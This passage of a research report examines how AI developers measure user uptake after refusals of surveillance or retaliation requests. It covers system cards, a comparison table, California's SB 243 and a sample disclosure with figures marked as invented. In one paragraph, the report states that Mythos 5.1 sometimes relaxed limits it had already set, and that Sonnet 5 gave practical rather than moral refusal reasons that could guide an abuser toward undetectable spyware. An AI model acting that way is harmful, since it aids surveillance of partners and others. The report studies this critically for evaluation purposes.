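The surveillance tests also seem to cover more than partners and relatives. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published on June 30, describes a substantially revised set of tests. In Anthropic's example, the model built a scheme for profiling people but declined to use it to classify social media posts, which sounds more like monitoring a group than checking a girlfriend's phone. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 did worse on surveillance than Mythos 5 when it ran without standing instructions, and that the instructions on claude.ai helped close the gap. Neither result shows how the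 models treat jealous partners.

Staff who read the transcripts noticed that Mythos 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, which is a reason for studies of real logs to code the assistant's later replies as well as the user's. They also noticed that Sonnet 5 sometimes gave practical rather than moral reasons for refusing. For instance, it refused a request for a network of fake accounts by saying the platform would detect and remove them. This also matters for studies of real logs, because a husband told only that his wife would notice a monitoring app may look for one she wouldn't notice.

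Changes in these scores over time are hard to interpret. Anthropic reported a harmless response rate for Fable 5 on claude.ai of 98.51% in June and 99.54% in September, which means the same model's failure rate fell by more than two-thirds. Anthropic attributes such differences to routine updates of its tests. A published uptake rate could also jump if the developer changed its definition of an alternative.

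### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI's main measure is similar. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026) reports a safe completion rate, the share of test conversations in which the model did nothing that OpenAI's policies disallow. The conversations resemble difficult ones from real use, and OpenAI chose cases that its earlier models had handled badly. The company warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

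An older card, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025), has categories closer to retaliation and surveillance. The model scored 0.803 on threatening harassment, compared with 0.672 for the earlier model o3, and 0.932 on personal data, compared with 0.925. A score of 0.803 means that about 80% of the replies to a set of hard prompts weren't unsafe. It doesn't measure what share of people who wanted to harass someone got help from ChatGPT, or whether the rest gave up.

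OpenAI has also measured replies in live traffic. In *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), it estimated that a GPT-5 update had cut by 65% the rate of replies that fell short of the company's standards for difficult mental health conversations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from the same month, added emotional reliance and mental health to the set of hard test conversations.

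In the October post, OpenAI also estimates that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is one message in 10,000, roughly the same as the rate of one exposure per 10,000 conversations assumed in the earlier calculations. OpenAI cautions that such conversations are hard to detect and measure, but it found enough of them to estimate how often they occur and whether its replies had improved. To estimate uptake for surveillance requests, it would need to find enough of those requests too, and then classify the users' next messages.

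A later OpenAI post, *ChatGPT recognize context in sensitive conversations*, from about May 2026, comes somewhat closer to retaliation. It covers noticing risks of self-harm and harm to others that become clear only over time. The Astra card describes a related safeguard that combines safety signals from several conversations. A system that can connect a man's threats against his ex across three chats could probably also detect that he has repeated a declined request. The user reaction OpenAI reports is that, in everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries that carry the safety information. This measures satisfaction, in conversations that mostly had nothing to do with harm.

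Graders can check a reply against developers' published rules of behaviour, but these rules don't include information about what users did next either. Anthropic's usage policy lists prohibited uses of Claude, and OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave.

### Which levels the documents reach

The table covers the documents above and four others. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 reports the same types of test as its other cards, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* includes mental health tests with simulated adversarial users. The other two are Anthropic's study of personal guidance and Google's study of its search warning, which wasn't about an AI assistant.

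| Document | Date | Response quality | Users' later turns | Clicks | Contacts | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent card | 2025 | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| OpenAI, sensitive conversations | October 2025 | Yes, in live traffic | – | – | – | – |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 addendum | October 2025 | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Anthropic, personal guidance study | April 2026 | Yes, for sycophancy | Pushback against guidance | – | – | – |
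| OpenAI, context post | About May 2026 | Yes, with user preference | – | – | – | – |
| Anthropic, Sonnet 5 card | June 2026 | Yes | Simulated users only | – | – | – |
| Anthropic, Opus 5 card | July 2026 | Yes | Simulated users only | – | – | – |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 update | August 2026 | Yes | Simulated users only | – | – | – |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 card | September 2026 | Yes | Simulated users only | – | – | – |
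| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra card | September 2026 | Yes | Simulated attackers only | – | – | – |
| Google, search warning study | 2026 | – | Repeat searches | Yes, with visits to services' websites | – | – |

A dash means that no such figure turned up, though the developer may have one. The columns for contacts and outcomes have no figures, and only Google's study has one for clicks. Among the studies of assistants, only Anthropic's guidance study counts what real users wrote next, but it counts disagreement with advice rather than reactions to a refusal. The table doesn't cover the model cards of Google, Meta and xAI or any of the companies' transparency reports, which could contain uptake figures.

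### What California will require

Some developers will soon have to publish one relevant number. California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, requires operators to tell users who express suicidal thoughts about crisis services. According to the law firm Skadden's summary, *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025), operators must also publish their procedures for these conversations on their websites.

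From July 1, 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Under Section 22603, in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, they must include "the number of times the operator has issued a crisis service provider referral notification" in the preceding calendar year, so on a plain reading the first reports will cover 2026. Operators must also describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. According to a California Legislature analysis, the reports may not include identifiers or personal information about users.

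It isn't obvious which assistants the law covers. According to a California Legislature analysis, the bill as of July 2025 defined a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. It excluded bots used only for customer service. Someone who talks to a general assistant about his marriage every evening might be using it as a companion, but the definition depends on what the system can do. The wording may also have changed before the bill passed.

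The number of referrals issued is a count of exposures, so it gives the denominator of an uptake rate but not the numerator. Under a similar rule, the operator of the reThink chatbot on Pornhub would have reported about 2.77 million displays but not the 46 people known to have contacted the helpline.

The count is also hard to interpret by itself. It could rise because more users are in danger, because the software has become more sensitive, or because the chatbot repeats itself. One user who sees the same hotline number ten times could add ten to the total. Another version of the bill, described in a third California Legislature analysis, would have required operators to count how often they detected suicidal thoughts and to undergo independent audits. Comparing detections with referrals would have given some idea of how often the chatbot made a referral after detecting a risk.

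None of this would include the husband, because the duty applies only to suicide and self-harm. If he wrote that he wanted to die, a crisis referral would be counted, but a suggestion to talk to his wife or to call a helpline for people who abuse their partners would not.

The law may still make better figures easier to produce. Bass, Berry & Sims' *California companion chatbot bill*, another law firm's summary, advises operators that they will need logs that can count referrals accurately and may have to renegotiate contracts with their suppliers. Once an operator can count the links it shows, counting clicks on them takes little extra work.

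Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* treats SB 243 as part of a broader wave of laws, so other places may adopt similar duties. We found no law that requires operators to report clicks, contacts or outcomes for either suicide or partner surveillance.

### Why the figures are missing

Timing is part of the explanation, because system cards mainly describe tests that developers run before a release, when the model has few real users who could take up an alternative. OpenAI says it keeps monitoring its test categories after launch, so it has some data from real use, but it doesn't say whether it looks at what users do after a refusal.

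OpenAI has said that rare conversations are hard to measure, but it published estimates for them anyway. Anthropic's privacy tool hides rare requests, but a total for 1,000 exposures would not identify anyone. California's law likewise requires totals and excludes personal information. Privacy explains the missing data on contacts and outcomes better than it explains the missing data on later turns.

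The lack of an agreed measure is also well documented, at least for the assistant's replies. OpenAI warns readers not to compare most scores in its earlier cards with those in its latest, because its policies, graders and test sets change. Comparing uptake between companies would be even harder than comparing one company's scores over time.

Legal exposure and commercial caution are plausible reasons for not publishing uptake rates, but no developer in the table gives them, so they remain inference. If a company published that a fifth of refused users had asked again for help with spyware, a victim's lawyer might ask what it had done about those accounts. Uptake rates may also look embarrassingly low. If a company reported clicks on 1% of its referrals, journalists could write that 99% of users ignore its safety advice, even if most of those users had dropped their plans, while competitors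 that published nothing would avoid the comparison.

### A minimum disclosure

A developer could publish a useful half-page summary using totals from its own logs. The figures below are invented, and the ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition of an exposure | A user's first refusal in March of a surveillance or retaliation request, if the reply included a specific alternative. "Can I help with anything else?" doesn't count |
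| Refusals and exposures | 1,600 refusals, of which 1,000 were exposures |
| Worked on the alternative in the chat | 30% of exposures as coded, 29% after correction (23–34%) |
| Asked again within a week, in any chat on the same account | 24% as coded, 22% after correction (19–26%) |
| Clicked on a referral | 3 of the 400 users who saw a link, or 0.75% (0.2–2.2%) |
| Coding errors for uptake | 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity |
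| Coding errors for repeated requests | 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity |
| Human labels for each measure | 200 cases with the behaviour and 400 without |

Readers could then recalculate the rate on whichever basis they need. For example, 29% uptake among exposures is about 18% of all refusals, assuming nobody works on an alternative the assistant never offered. Readers could also see that three clicks are too few to conclude much about the link.

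The developer should also report the share of users who both worked on the alternative and asked again. In the example, 29% worked on the alternative and 22% asked again. Without the overlap, the share who did neither could be anywhere from 49%, if no one did both, to 71%, if everyone who asked again also worked on the alternative.

The developer could estimate the coding errors using chats from users who had agreed to let people read them, and it should disclose that it used only those chats. Anthropic already reports margins of error for many of its test scores, so its readers would be familiar with intervals.

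A system card published on launch day can't include uptake figures, but developers could add a table of them in an update once the model has been in use for a few months. OpenAI amended the Astra card on September 9, 22 and 29, within four weeks of publishing it.
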